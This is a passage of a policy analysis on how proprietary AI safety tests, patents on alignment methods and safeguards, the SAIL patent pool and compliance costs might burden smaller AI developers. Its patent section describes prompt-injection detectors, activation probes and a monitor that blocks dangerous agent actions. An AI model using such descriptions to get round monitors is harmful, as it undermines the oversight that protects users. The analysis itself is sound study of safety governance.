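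OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only a "verbal agreement", Epoch said in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's better safeguard is a set of problems whose solutions it keeps from OpenAI. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main private set. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% of those OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference was statistically significant.

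These scores give no good reason to suspect cheating. But the main set had only 53 problems with withheld solutions, too few to rule out a modest advantage. If a regulator relied on such a test, OpenAI's competitors could also fairly complain that only OpenAI can practise on the real questions.

Epoch AI has offered more equal terms for a later test made up of unsolved research problems. Anyone can read these problems, because nobody knows the solutions. Companies pay for access to the software that checks proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises on its *FrontierMath* open problems page to grant that access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". The promise resembles the non-discrimination part of FRAND, but it sets no limit on the price. This design could suit few safety tests, since it only works when software can check an answer that no person has found.

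### Biology tests and open software

Tests of dangerous biological knowledge have a stronger reason for secrecy than contamination, because detailed questions and answers could help someone do harm. SecureBio, a US non-profit, restricts access to its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a less sensitive substitute, WMDP, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after filtering out the most sensitive material.

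The public test is easier to contaminate and less informative about practical skill. A developer that needed to show its model could not help with difficult laboratory work might therefore depend on a restricted test. The restricted test's owner could reasonably refuse to send the questions to an unknown start-up. The owner would have less reason to refuse to run the test itself and report the score, so that refusal would deserve more suspicion.

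Software is the part of an evaluation suite least likely to give anyone control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released its Inspect framework in May 2024 under the permissive MIT licence. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of test items, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. Any developer can use the framework to run its own tests or the many public ones that other groups have written for it. An evaluator can also use Inspect to run secret test items, so free software doesn't guarantee access to the test.

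### What the AI laws ask for

The EU comes closest to requiring a shared evaluation suite. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The accompanying code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, lists kinds of evidence, such as question sets, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but doesn't name a suite. It also allows substitutes for tests that involve classified material.

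Two parts of the code could still push developers toward the same tests. Signatories can do less if they show that a model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, and scores on up-to-date benchmarks form part of the proof. This comparison works only if both models were tested on the same benchmarks. Signatories must also normally bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless a proper search finds none. If only a few organisations can test for biological risks, the questions they prefer could become the market default even though the code never mentions those questions.

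The US state laws leave developers more choice, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act names an evaluation suite or requires a passing score. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

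Illinois will go further in 2028, when large developers will start to need annual independent audits. The audit requirement doesn't specify a test suite either, and an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without testing the model. But auditors have good reasons to prefer a test they can repeat for each client and defend if someone challenges their work. If the few firms able to do these audits all bought the same suite, a developer might struggle to hire an auditor who would accept another.

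So far, developers can write their own tests or combine public ones, and no test suite meets the first two conditions for a chokepoint. But a developer that chooses its own test can choose an easy one. Regulators that want comparable results will be tempted to name a specific suite, and older disputes over private standards show what rights the suite's owner would keep.

### Can the public read a required test?

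The EU's 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* ruling in favour of public access concerned four harmonised standards linked to rules on toys and chemicals. Two campaign groups had asked the Commission for copies in 2018, and it refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, according to the case note *Is it really all about the money*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to the question of required tests in a case about cigarettes. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods that the EU had not published. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understate emissions, because smokers partly cover small filter holes that the laboratory test leaves open. In April 2026 the Court ruled that the foundation must be able to check compliance using the required methods,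 and that access to them must be general, effective, non-discriminatory and free of charge. The EU has to pay for that access, particularly where somebody owns rights in the standards, according to the Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026).

The foundation still lost its main argument. In *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation could not use the lack of official publication to demand a different test, because it had been able to read the methods. A developer who had been able to read an outdated AI test could not use that argument to escape it either.

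The cigarette ruling would be difficult to apply to a secret AI test, because publishing the test's questions can make it unreliable, whereas a laboratory can publish how it measures tar without making the measurement less accurate. A court might accept a compromise in which the authorities publish the method and scoring rules but not the live questions. Outsiders could then run similar tests, but they could not reproduce an official score, which is what the foundation wanted to do. No court has decided whether partial access would be enough.

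These rulings don't abolish copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the cigarette judgment and emphasised that it left copyright protection untouched. ISO and its sister body IEC are trying to limit the effect of the 2024 ruling. They sued the Commission in December 2024, arguing that it should have consulted them about requests for access and considered separately whether the public interest extends to international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025).

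US courts have reached a similar result through fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Public.Resource.Org had posted standards from ASTM, a private standards body, and other organisations. A trial court examined 217 of them and found that posting 184 was fair use because the law had incorporated them. Posting another 32, which the law had not incorporated, infringed copyright, and posting the remaining one was partly fair use and partly infringement, according to the legal research site Midpage. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case* reports that an appeals court upheld the result in 2023 but warned that the outcome might have been different for a commercial copier.

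A commercial case has since reached the courts. UpCodes, a company that publishes building rules online, posted ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence. Philadelphia and many other places had made them law by adopting a model building code, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). In April 2026 another appeals court agreed that the copying was probably fair use, even though UpCodes is a business. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) notes that the ruling only refused ASTM a preliminary injunction, so it isn't a final decision. *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications*, from the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues that the court misapplied a recent Supreme Court decision on when copying serves a new purpose.

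The 32 infringing standards may matter as much for AI tests as the 184 others. Together they suggest that a test suite named in a law could lose much of its copyright protection, while one that developers use only because auditors expect it would probably keep all of it. Fair use, like a licensing promise, doesn't give anyone access to questions that the owner has kept secret.

### Billing codes and securities numbers

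The American Medical Association (AMA) owns the codes that US doctors use to describe their services on insurance claims. In 1983 it gave the federal agency that runs Medicare a free licence to use them. In return, the agency agreed not to use a competing system and to require the codes in its programmes. Practice Management, a publisher that resold the AMA's code book, sued to have the copyright declared invalid after the AMA refused it a bigger discount.

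In 1997 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the AMA's codes remained under copyright even though the government required their use. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had trouble getting the codes, and they worried that removing copyright would discourage private groups from producing such codes. But they found that the AMA had misused its copyright by making the agency promise not to use a competitor's codes, so it could not enforce the copyright against Practice Management.

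The agency had protected its own access to the codes but not that of everyone else who had to use them. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake if it negotiated a free copy of a test for its own staff but left developers to pay whatever the owner asked. The ruling would help developers if the owner had demanded exclusivity, but it would help little if the regulator chose one test and the owner had asked for nothing in return.

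The ISIN case concerned the price of ISINs, the twelve-character codes, based on an ISO standard, that identify shares and bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) was the only organisation appointed to issue them for US securities. European banks needed the codes to report to authorities and settle trades, and had no substitute. S&P charged data companies such as Bloomberg for distributing the codes, and also charged banks that merely received them from those companies. The European Commission suspected that these prices were unfair, because ISO's principles allowed the issuer to recover only its costs.

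In November 2011 the Commission made S&P's commitments binding for five years. S&P stopped charging banks and other indirect users in Europe. It also agreed to sell the basic records separately from its other data for $15,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. S&P did not admit breaking the law.

The S&P case may be the most useful precedent for pricing a required test, because S&P's power came from its official role rather than a better product. A similar remedy could require an evaluator to sell the test without expensive advice and let customers and regulators rely on the result for free. The evaluator's costs would be harder to measure than S&P's, which could issue another number cheaply. Each use of a secret test risks exposing its questions, so a fair fee would have to include part of the cost of replacing them.

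### Should private organisations run the tests?

Governments have good reasons to use private evaluators. Good tests need specialists who can write realistic questions and recognise a dangerous answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the EU, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI. Private organisations can also update a test faster than an ISO committee can revise a standard.

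Somebody has to pay to build and maintain these tests. Epoch approached several potential funders before its agreement with OpenAI, which suggests that money for difficult tests was scarce. If every required test had to be free and public, private groups might build fewer of them, and contamination would spoil those they did build. The AMA made a similar argument about its codes, but the argument is more convincing for AI tests because an evaluator has to keep investing to stop a test from becoming useless.

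Conflicts of interest are also a problem, because developers can fund a test, help design it, and supply the access needed to run it. An evaluator that depends on a few large developers has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if nobody asks it for a favour. Broad membership, as at MLCommons, reduces dependence on any one company, but members still share an interest in a test that most of their products can pass.

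*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues more broadly that company-led evaluations position the industry as the technical authority and steer governments toward voluntary standards. Its example is Anthropic's 2024 argument that the science of evaluation was too new for prescriptive legislation. The paper doesn't claim that the tests are necessarily ineffective. Anthropic's argument can also serve the company's interests and still be right. While the science is immature, a law that named one test suite would risk locking in a poor test and giving its owner lasting power.

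Competition between evaluators would keep prices down and shorten queues, but developers could look for the most lenient evaluator, and evaluators would have a reason to win business by making passing easier. A single evaluator would avoid this problem but create a monopoly. Regulators could reduce the risk of leniency by choosing which evaluator each developer uses or by setting one pass mark for all evaluators.

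A public body could also hold the secret questions. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a similar voluntary programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The programme's first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet replace private tests of dangerous abilities.

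## Could patents on alignment methods block other developers?

A developer whose model fails a required safety test has to change how the model behaves, and another company may hold a patent on the method for doing so. For now, such a patent is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Researchers published the basic methods years ago, the patents on refinements look narrow, and developers can usually get a similar result another way. The risk would grow if a rule specified a patented refinement.

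Alignment methods are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In training on human feedback, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. Training on written principles replaces many of those human judgements with a document that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Classifiers are separate programs that check users' messages or the model's answers and block harmful content. Developers use interpretability tools to examine the calculations inside a model, for example to find signs that it is about to help with something dangerous.

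### What the leading developers have patented

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a study by the patent consultancy PatentVest, examined all 69 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) that OpenAI owned in July and found none on alignment methods. OpenAI had filed 49 of the families itself and acquired the other 20 with two start-ups. Most of OpenAI's own filings protect products, such as its video generator and its agents that operate a computer.

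A product patent can still cover a safeguard. One of OpenAI's applications describes software that reads a model's account of what it is about to do on a computer and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. A regulator might well want that check on every agent that operates a computer. PatentVest also relied mainly on the patents' descriptions, which are usually much broader than the claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define what an owner can stop others from doing.

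Anthropic has 39 patents in 18 families, according to GreyB. By PatentVest's count, it filed about one of those families itself and acquired nearly all the rest, the oldest from IBM. Some of the 39 are closer to alignment than anything PatentVest found at OpenAI. They include patents on training a question-answering system to avoid adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make it fail) and on reducing statistical bias. None of the titles mentions human feedback or written principles.

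Because of the eighteen-month delay before publication, most patent applications the laboratories have filed since June 2025 are still unpublished in December 2026. A published safety paper doesn't prove that its method is free to use, because the company could have filed patent applications first, as OpenAI did for its video generator the day before announcing it.

### Two patents on safeguards

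Security vendors have patented safeguards more directly. HiddenLayer, a Texas company, owns several US patents on detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes a model misbehave. A system normally infringes a patent only if it has every element of at least one claim, so whether another developer's detector infringes depends on exactly what the claims cover.

HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, granted in March 2025, covers a way of screening prompts before they reach a model. All three of the patent's independent claims require the screening software to be "executing in a monitoring environment remote from the model environment", to use at least two classifiers trained on different types of attack, and to respond according to which type it finds.

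Another HiddenLayer patent, *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, covers detecting an attack from "an intermediate result" (an activation) captured inside the model. Its independent claims apply only to multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images.

| Safeguard | Remote-screening patent | Activation patent |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service screens prompts with several specialised classifiers and responds according to the type of attack | Probably covered | Not covered |
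| One classifier screens prompts on the developer's own servers | Not covered | Not covered |
| A filter checks only the model's answers | Not covered | Not covered |
| A classifier reads activations inside a text-only model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A classifier reads activations inside a multimodal model and blocks malicious prompts | Not covered if it runs alongside the model | Probably covered |

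A large developer can probably avoid the remote-screening patent by running its classifiers alongside its model, although a court might have to decide how far apart two systems must be to count as "remote". Small developers are more likely to buy screening from an outside service, the arrangement the patent describes. HiddenLayer would have more reason to sue a rival service than the rival's customers, but those customers could still lose their supplier or pay more.

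The activation patent could matter more to large developers. Anthropic has described a safeguard in which a probe reads Claude's activations and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. Claude accepts images as well as text, so this safeguard has several of the elements in HiddenLayer's claims. Whether it has all of them could depend on details such as whether the probe classifies a prompt as malicious or only the larger classifier does. Because the safeguard is effective and adds so little to computing costs, a regulator could easily come to regard it as the state of the art.

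HiddenLayer has also patented a way to train these classifiers, in *GenAI prompt injection classifier training using prompt attack structures*. Each patent alone leaves other developers many alternatives, but a large portfolio can block one alternative after another, as the SawStop case showed.

### Published research and the limits on software patents

Nobody can validly patent a method that was already public, or an obvious variation on it. Patent lawyers call this earlier public knowledge prior art, and there is a lot of it on alignment. Google DeepMind described training on human feedback in June 2017, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published a version for language models in 2022. Anthropic researchers proposed training on written principles the same year, according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content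 Detection in the Real World* (2023) describes a classifier for hateful, violent and other harmful text.

The United States gives inventors one year to file after they publish their own work, and Europe generally gives them no grace period. Anyone who had not already applied is therefore too late to patent what these papers disclosed.

Prior art can also invalidate a granted patent. HiddenLayer applied for its remote-screening patent in March 2024, after OpenAI's classifier paper came out. The patent lists only four research papers as references, and OpenAI's is not among them. A challenger could ask a court to consider that paper, but would still need evidence that the specific combination of remote, specialised classifiers was known or obvious.

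Companies can still patent improvements on prior art. Everyone can use the human-feedback method from 2022, but a company could patent a version that resists attacks better. Developers might need that version if the law required the state of the art, though the old method might be enough if the law required only that a model refuse certain requests.

#### Software patents in the United States

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and under the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision, carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit applied this rule to AI, holding that using generic machine learning on a new kind of data is not patentable without an improvement to the machine learning itself. A patent on using an ordinary classifier to spot dangerous chemistry questions might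 well fail that test.

The patent office has been more receptive to patents on new training methods. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, also in 2025, a panel led by the office's director accepted that a method for training a model on new tasks while preserving its earlier skills improved how the model works. The office made the decision binding on its examiners that November, but courts do not have to follow it. An alignment method that changes how training works therefore has a better chance of a patent than one that applies known training methods to safety.

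Examiners still object to individual applications, as three examples from Prosecution Insights, a site that reproduces patent office correspondence, show. One examiner rejected claims to finding and replacing malicious content in a database response, saying they covered an abstract idea. Another found it obvious to check whether a model's response is authorised before showing it to the user. A third objected that a claim to preventing the "execution" of an attack was unclear because it could mean stopping the model from following an instruction or stopping a computer from running code. These rejections may not be final, because applicants often narrow their claims and try again.

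#### Software patents in Europe

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patentability, but the European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents on software that solves a technical problem in a new and non-obvious way. Under its guidelines, classifying documents solely by their text serves a linguistic purpose, not a technical one. A patent application for a filter for hateful language might therefore fail in Europe, while one for a defence against attacks on a computer system would have a better chance.

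Patents apply only in the countries that grant them. HiddenLayer's US patents would not stop a developer from running the same safeguard entirely in Europe. They could still affect a European developer that runs its model in a US data centre.

### Designing around a patent, and proving infringement

Developers can make a model safer in many ways. If a patent covered one way of collecting human feedback, a developer could collect it differently or rely more on written principles. Retraining a model costs more than replacing a classifier and may change the model's other abilities, so the developer would also need to retest it.

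The owner of a patent on a training method may struggle to block the use of a finished model, because running the model does not repeat the training. European patent law extends protection to products obtained directly from a patented process, but it isn't settled whether a trained model counts as such a product. The United States has a similar rule for imports, which the Federal Circuit limited to physical goods in 2003. So a company might train a model abroad and use it in the United States without infringing a US patent on the training method. It would be harder to avoid infringing a patent that also claimed the system running the model.

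A patent owner may be unable to tell whether a developer has used its training method. An outsider can see that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but human feedback, written principles or a classifier could all produce that refusal. The developer keeps the training data, software and intermediate versions of the model private. US courts can order the developer to hand over documents during a lawsuit, but the patent owner first needs enough evidence to bring a credible case. European courts usually order less disclosure.

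#### How documentation changes the odds

Safety laws weaken this protection by requiring developers to write down what they did. The AI Act makes most developers of general-purpose models document their training methods and main design choices and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. California's mandatory safety frameworks may also reveal methods, though developers can remove trade secrets before publication.

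A patent owner cannot get a competitor's file by asking the AI Office, because the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. But the owner would know that the file exists, which makes it easier to ask a court for that specific document. This matters especially in Europe, where courts dislike broad searches. A published framework might also give the owner enough evidence to start a lawsuit.

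Lemley and Shapiro's formula shows how much documents that help prove use could be worth to a patent owner. Suppose an alignment patent has a 40% chance of being valid, and without documents its owner has a 25% chance of proving that a developer used the method. The owner's overall chance of winning is then 10%. If the method is worth $1 per user and the owner gets half the gains from a deal, the benchmark royalty is five cents per user. If documents raise the chance of proving use to 90% and the chance of validity stays at 40%, the overall chance rises to 36% and the royalty to 18 cents.

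A developer can also use its documents to clear itself by showing that it used a different method. In the United States, documents can support a defence for companies that used an invention commercially at least a year before the patent application. Even developers that fear patent suits therefore have reason to keep good records, though on balance a documentation duty probably helps owners of training patents.

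### Do the EU's rules name alignment methods?

Signatories to the EU's code for general-purpose models commit to results and processes. Those with the most powerful models must adopt safety measures that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks. The code lists examples, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse certain requests, but it doesn't make any of them compulsory or specify how to do them. A developer could monitor inputs without using HiddenLayer's remote classifiers, and train a model to refuse requests without using any patented version of human feedback.

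The AI Act similarly lists attacks that developers of high-risk systems must guard against where appropriate, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but lets them choose the defences. EN 18286 and the draft European standards on risk management and logging also cover processes rather than ways of training a model.

Engineers writing the robustness and cybersecurity standards may want to specify a defence they know works. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) notes that CEN-CENELEC's patent rules could give rise to standard-essential patents (SEPs) in AI. A clause such as "monitor inputs for attacks" is far too general to create an SEP, but one requiring separate classifiers for named types of attack would come close to HiddenLayer's patent claims.

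### The Shared AI License Foundation

Some of the largest AI companies have started sharing patents before any standard requires them to. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), known as SAIL, launched on 8 April with Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as founding board members. Block and Figma also joined, while eBay and TD Bank Group became board observers. SAIL is a patent pool in the broad sense, because its members license their patents to one another.

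Members pay no royalties for the licence, which CMS describes as worldwide and non-exclusive, with no right to transfer it or grant sublicences. It covers patents used for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and their supporting software, including training software. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that it excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of models.

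Any organisation can apply to join SAIL if it accepts the terms and is not on certain US government restricted lists. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for some smaller companies. In April, notable non-members included OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI, according to Scherer. SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May, Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*.

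#### How many patents do members share?

Published figures for SAIL's patents differ widely, and the largest are misleading. SAIL's announcement mentions more than 33,000 patent families, in all fields of technology, that its members have acquired or filed since 2019. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* calls these 33,000 patents, although one family can contain several patents. Scherer describes them as patents on foundational AI, which cannot be right, because the same article says that only 4.3% of IBM's portfolio, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's would qualify for the licence. Marks & Clerk's figure of more than 20,000 also counts patents that members own, not patents that are licensed.

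The article's figures for Anthropic allow a better estimate. About 41.2% of Anthropic's portfolio would qualify, or seven of the roughly 17 families that PatentVest counted. Anthropic contributes 0.3% of all qualifying patents, so the total would be 7 ÷ 0.003, or about 2,300 families. Because 0.3% is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 2,000 to 2,800. IBM and Microsoft would supply about 92% of the total.

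#### Does the licence cover safety methods?

Neither SAIL's announcement nor Scherer's article puts safety methods in a separate category, so each method has to fit the general terms. Training on human feedback or written principles probably qualifies as model training. A classifier or interpretability tool that works with a general-purpose model seems to count as supporting software. But a safety check inside the application that an agent uses to click and type might fall under the exclusion for user applications, and a filter built for medical chatbots might count as specific to one field.

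The licence limits what members can charge each other, but it gives non-members no rights. A small developer that doesn't join can't use SAIL to demand a licence on FRAND terms from IBM or Microsoft.

Like a specialist watermark firm facing royalty-free rules, a security vendor that hopes to license its safeguards has little reason to join, because its largest potential customers could then use them for free. HiddenLayer is not among the launch members, so membership gives a developer no right to use HiddenLayer's patents.

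#### A defence against outsiders?

SAIL presents itself as a defence against firms that buy patents to sue. It can help when a member sells a patent, because the buyer normally has to respect existing licences. It does not protect members against patents that no member has ever owned. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT-6, reports that a little-known Texas company sued both developers on 12 November over five patents. The patents cover features such as memory and reasoning, not alignment. Anthropic's membership of SAIL could not prevent the suit.

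Open-source advocates object to the $25,000 fee. SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network, which protects Linux software from patent suits and grew to thousands of members while it was free to join. The fee is small compared with the cost of a patent suit, and is a quarter of the $100,000 royalty that the developer in the earlier worked example would pay under competition. But a start-up that has never received a patent threat may reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere.

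SAIL's reach is the larger concern. Linda Biel, who manages it, told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with "a history of not respecting IP rights". Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practises in China, wants the Chinese government to set up a similar pool for domestic developers. Separate American and Chinese pools would protect developers from large companies in their own country but would not resolve disputes between the two groups. Daniel Castro of ITIF thinks SAIL's membership could "snowball" because each new member makes joining more valuable to the next. That is plausible, but OpenAI's and Google's patents would add much more to the pool than another bank's.

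A patent-sharing agreement would cover only patents, even if every large developer joined. PatentVest reports that OpenAI keeps some of its training science secret instead of patenting it. A small developer could have a licence to every published alignment method and still not know which data, settings and sequence of training steps make a leading model safe. If regulators based the required level of safety on what the best models achieve, lacking that knowledge could hold small developers back more than any patent.

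## What would proprietary requirements cost smaller developers?

A developer with $2m in annual revenue and one with $2bn may need many of the same licences, tests and certificates. Some cost the same whatever the buyer's size, and the larger developer has more power to negotiate the price of the rest.

### Why size matters

A fee that rises with revenue can still take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. The Cradle to Cradle Products Innovation Institute's *Cradle to Cradle Certified® Products Program Fees Schedule* (2026), which covers certification of sustainable products, sets an annual fee of $1,300 for companies with less than $2.5m in revenue and $18,200 for those with more than $500m. A company with $2bn in revenue therefore pays 14 times as much as one with $2m, although its revenue is 1,000 times as large.

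Large companies can also get patent licences by offering licences to their own patents in exchange, which a developer with no patents can't do. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), written to support the EU's abandoned regulation on standard-essential patents (SEPs), estimates that mobile patents earn €14bn to €18bn a year in royalties. It values the licences that companies swap at another €4bn.

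Small developers can rarely afford to go to court. A UK minister, quoted in NIPC News' *Latest Consultation on Standard Essential Patent Licensing* (2025), said one recent SEP case had cost £31.5m. That is about twenty years of revenue for the $2m developer and 2% of one year's revenue for the $2bn one. A dispute with a small firm would normally cost much less, but the bill can still exceed the price of the licence. One firm told the Commission that it had spent tens of thousands of euros on a lawsuit over a licence worth a few thousand.

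Influencing a standard before it takes effect is expensive too. If an engineer costs $180,000 a year, sending one to standards meetings for a quarter of their time would cost the small developer more than 2% of its revenue. The president of ACT, the Apple-funded app developers' group, said that the United States might send 50 or 60 engineers to a meeting and China 500. Those are rough national totals, but one part-time delegate would struggle to influence a meeting that large.

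A small developer often buys its model from a company that sells competing products and could gain by raising the developer's costs. Some of these companies also help steer C2PA, the signed-metadata coalition. The BBC and Sony also sit on the steering committee, according to C2PA's *Membership* page, and their presence makes it harder for the AI companies to run C2PA purely for their own benefit.

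### A cost ledger for two developers

Few organisations publish prices for AI compliance, so most figures in this ledger are estimates. The ledger covers the first year and excludes royalties. Percentages are shares of annual revenue.

| Cost | $2m developer | $2bn developer | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA specification and basic certificate | $0 | $0 | Published price |
| Copies of 20 standards | $4,000 (0.2%) | $4,000 (0.0002%) | Estimate |
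| Staff time to pass C2PA's conformance programme | $20,000 (1%) | $20,000 (0.001%) | Estimate |
| Independent evaluation or audit | $50,000 (2.5%) | $500,000 (0.025%) | Estimate |
| Membership of the SAIL patent pool | $25,000 (1.25%) | $25,000 (0.00125%) | Published price, before any discount |
| Patent check for one product | $30,000 (1.5%) | $500,000 (0.025%) | Estimate from Commission data |
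| Negotiating patent licences | $30,000 (1.5%) | $170,000 (0.0085%) | Estimate from Commission data |
| **Total** | **$159,000 (8%)** | **$1,219,000 (0.06%)** | |

The estimates assume $200 per standard and six weeks of an engineer's time for C2PA. The audit figures are guesses, and the real cost could easily be half or double. For patent checks, 13 companies reported costs to the Commission that averaged €155,000 per product, with a median between €10,000 and €50,000. The small developer's figure is the midpoint of that median range, and the large developer's is the bottom of the top bracket.

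One small firm estimated its negotiating costs at €20,000 to €40,000 a year. The Commission estimates that negotiating a licence between two large companies costs the two sides a combined €2m or more. The ledger spreads one company's half of that over a typical six-year licence and converts euros to dollars at one to one, as the Commission does.

On these figures, the large developer spends nearly eight times as much as the small one, but the small one spends about 130 times as large a share of its revenue. The small developer's total is close to a worst case, because the developer could decline to join SAIL and might never need an outside audit. Illinois, for example, requires audits only of large developers.

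Patents account for $85,000 of the small developer's bill, or just over half. The other $74,000 would remain even if open licensing made every required technique free to use.

Royalties would add to these costs, and their form matters as much as their level. A royalty of 1% of revenue would take the same share from both developers, but a flat royalty of $100,000 a year, the competitive price in the earlier worked example, would take 5% of the small developer's revenue and 0.005% of the large one's.

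#### C2PA's queue

Certificate authorities set their own prices for C2PA certificates, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. Leo Grove, chief executive of the certificate seller SSL.com, argues in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that conformance testing adds costs small teams struggle to meet. SSL.com gives away basic certificates partly for that reason, though it also hopes to sell services to larger customers.

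Conformance could become more expensive. Applicants initially assessed their own infrastructure, but C2PA planned to move towards independent checks, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Other certification schemes give a rough idea of possible fees. The OpenID Foundation's older *OpenID Certification Fee Schedule* lists a fee of $3,500 for non-members for each deployment of its login standard, and the FIDO Alliance charges non-members $18,000 to certify a product that checks identity documents. Fees in that range would take another 0.2% to 0.9% of the small developer's revenue.

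Waiting may be a bigger burden than any fee. By 14 May 2026, just over 11 months after the programme began, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. At that pace, C2PA would need more than three and a half years to process them all, though it expects to speed up and some may never apply. In the meantime, C2PA's checking tool will label a signature made with an unlisted certificate "valid" instead of "trusted".

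### What small firms say about wireless patents

The Commission's impact assessment includes one of the few surveys of small firms that use wireless and other patented standards. Joachim Henkel of the Technical University of Munich prepared the survey in late 2022. The Commission acknowledges that the 39 replies are not representative. Associations of companies that pay for patents helped distribute the survey. Two respondents had at least 250 employees, and one described itself as a licensing intermediary.

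In the report's survey, 18 of the 22 small firms that gave an opinion (82%) said they lacked the resources to negotiate with a patent owner or go to court. Only seven firms in the whole survey said they had obtained an SEP licence. Lack of information seems to have been just as big a problem, since 18 of 20 firms said they did not know what a fair price would be.

In a separate public consultation, five of eight small companies said licensing costs led them to settle quickly because litigation would cost more, compared with six of 25 large companies. The samples are tiny, but the difference is what one would expect if small firms can't afford to litigate.

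Small firms also avoid paying more often than these answers suggest. Henkel interviewed 12 European makers of connected devices, mostly start-ups, in a 2022 study that the Commission cites. Patent owners had approached four of them, and only one took a licence. Major patent owners typically sign licences with just 100 to 200 companies, because smaller firms' sales don't justify the cost of negotiating with them or, in many cases, suing them.

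That protection is unreliable. An owner can demand royalties for past use once the firm has grown, and some owners sue a few small firms to frighten the rest. The protection also doesn't help a developer that needs a rival's detector or secret safety test, because the developer can't use either without permission.

Patent pools seem to lower the cost of arranging a licence. The Commission estimates the average at €300,000 to €600,000 through a pool, compared with €2m to €11m when a major patent owner negotiates directly. These figures include both sides' costs. Even the pool figure is very large for a $2m developer, but pools do license smaller firms.

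#### The fight over reform

The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft assessment a positive opinion, but the proposal it supported met strong opposition. *The Proposed EU Regulation for Standard Essential Patents*, a brief by Erixon, Guinea and Pandya from the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, argues that the proposal would have undermined innovation and caused legal confusion. The Commission itself forecast that companies using the patents would gain about €24m a year while owners would lose about €29m, which helps explain why patent owners objected.

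ACT blames "a handful of big companies" for the Commission's retreat and says the retreat leaves small firms facing an unfair system. Apple, which funds ACT, would also have benefited from stronger protection for patent users. We can't learn much from this about how small firms fare, and the survey is too small to settle the question.

In 2025 the UK government proposed a remedy aimed more directly at smaller developers. It would have given firms, "especially" small and medium-sized ones, a quick, affordable way to get an independent ruling on a licence rate. The government rejected that plan in October 2026, along with compulsory patent disclosure and limits on injunctions. C4IP (2026), a US group that campaigns for stronger patent rights, welcomed the decision. Brachmann reported that the government is exploring a court-linked procedure instead. That might eventually help, but for now a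 small developer would need an ordinary lawsuit to get a ruling.

### Open-weight developers

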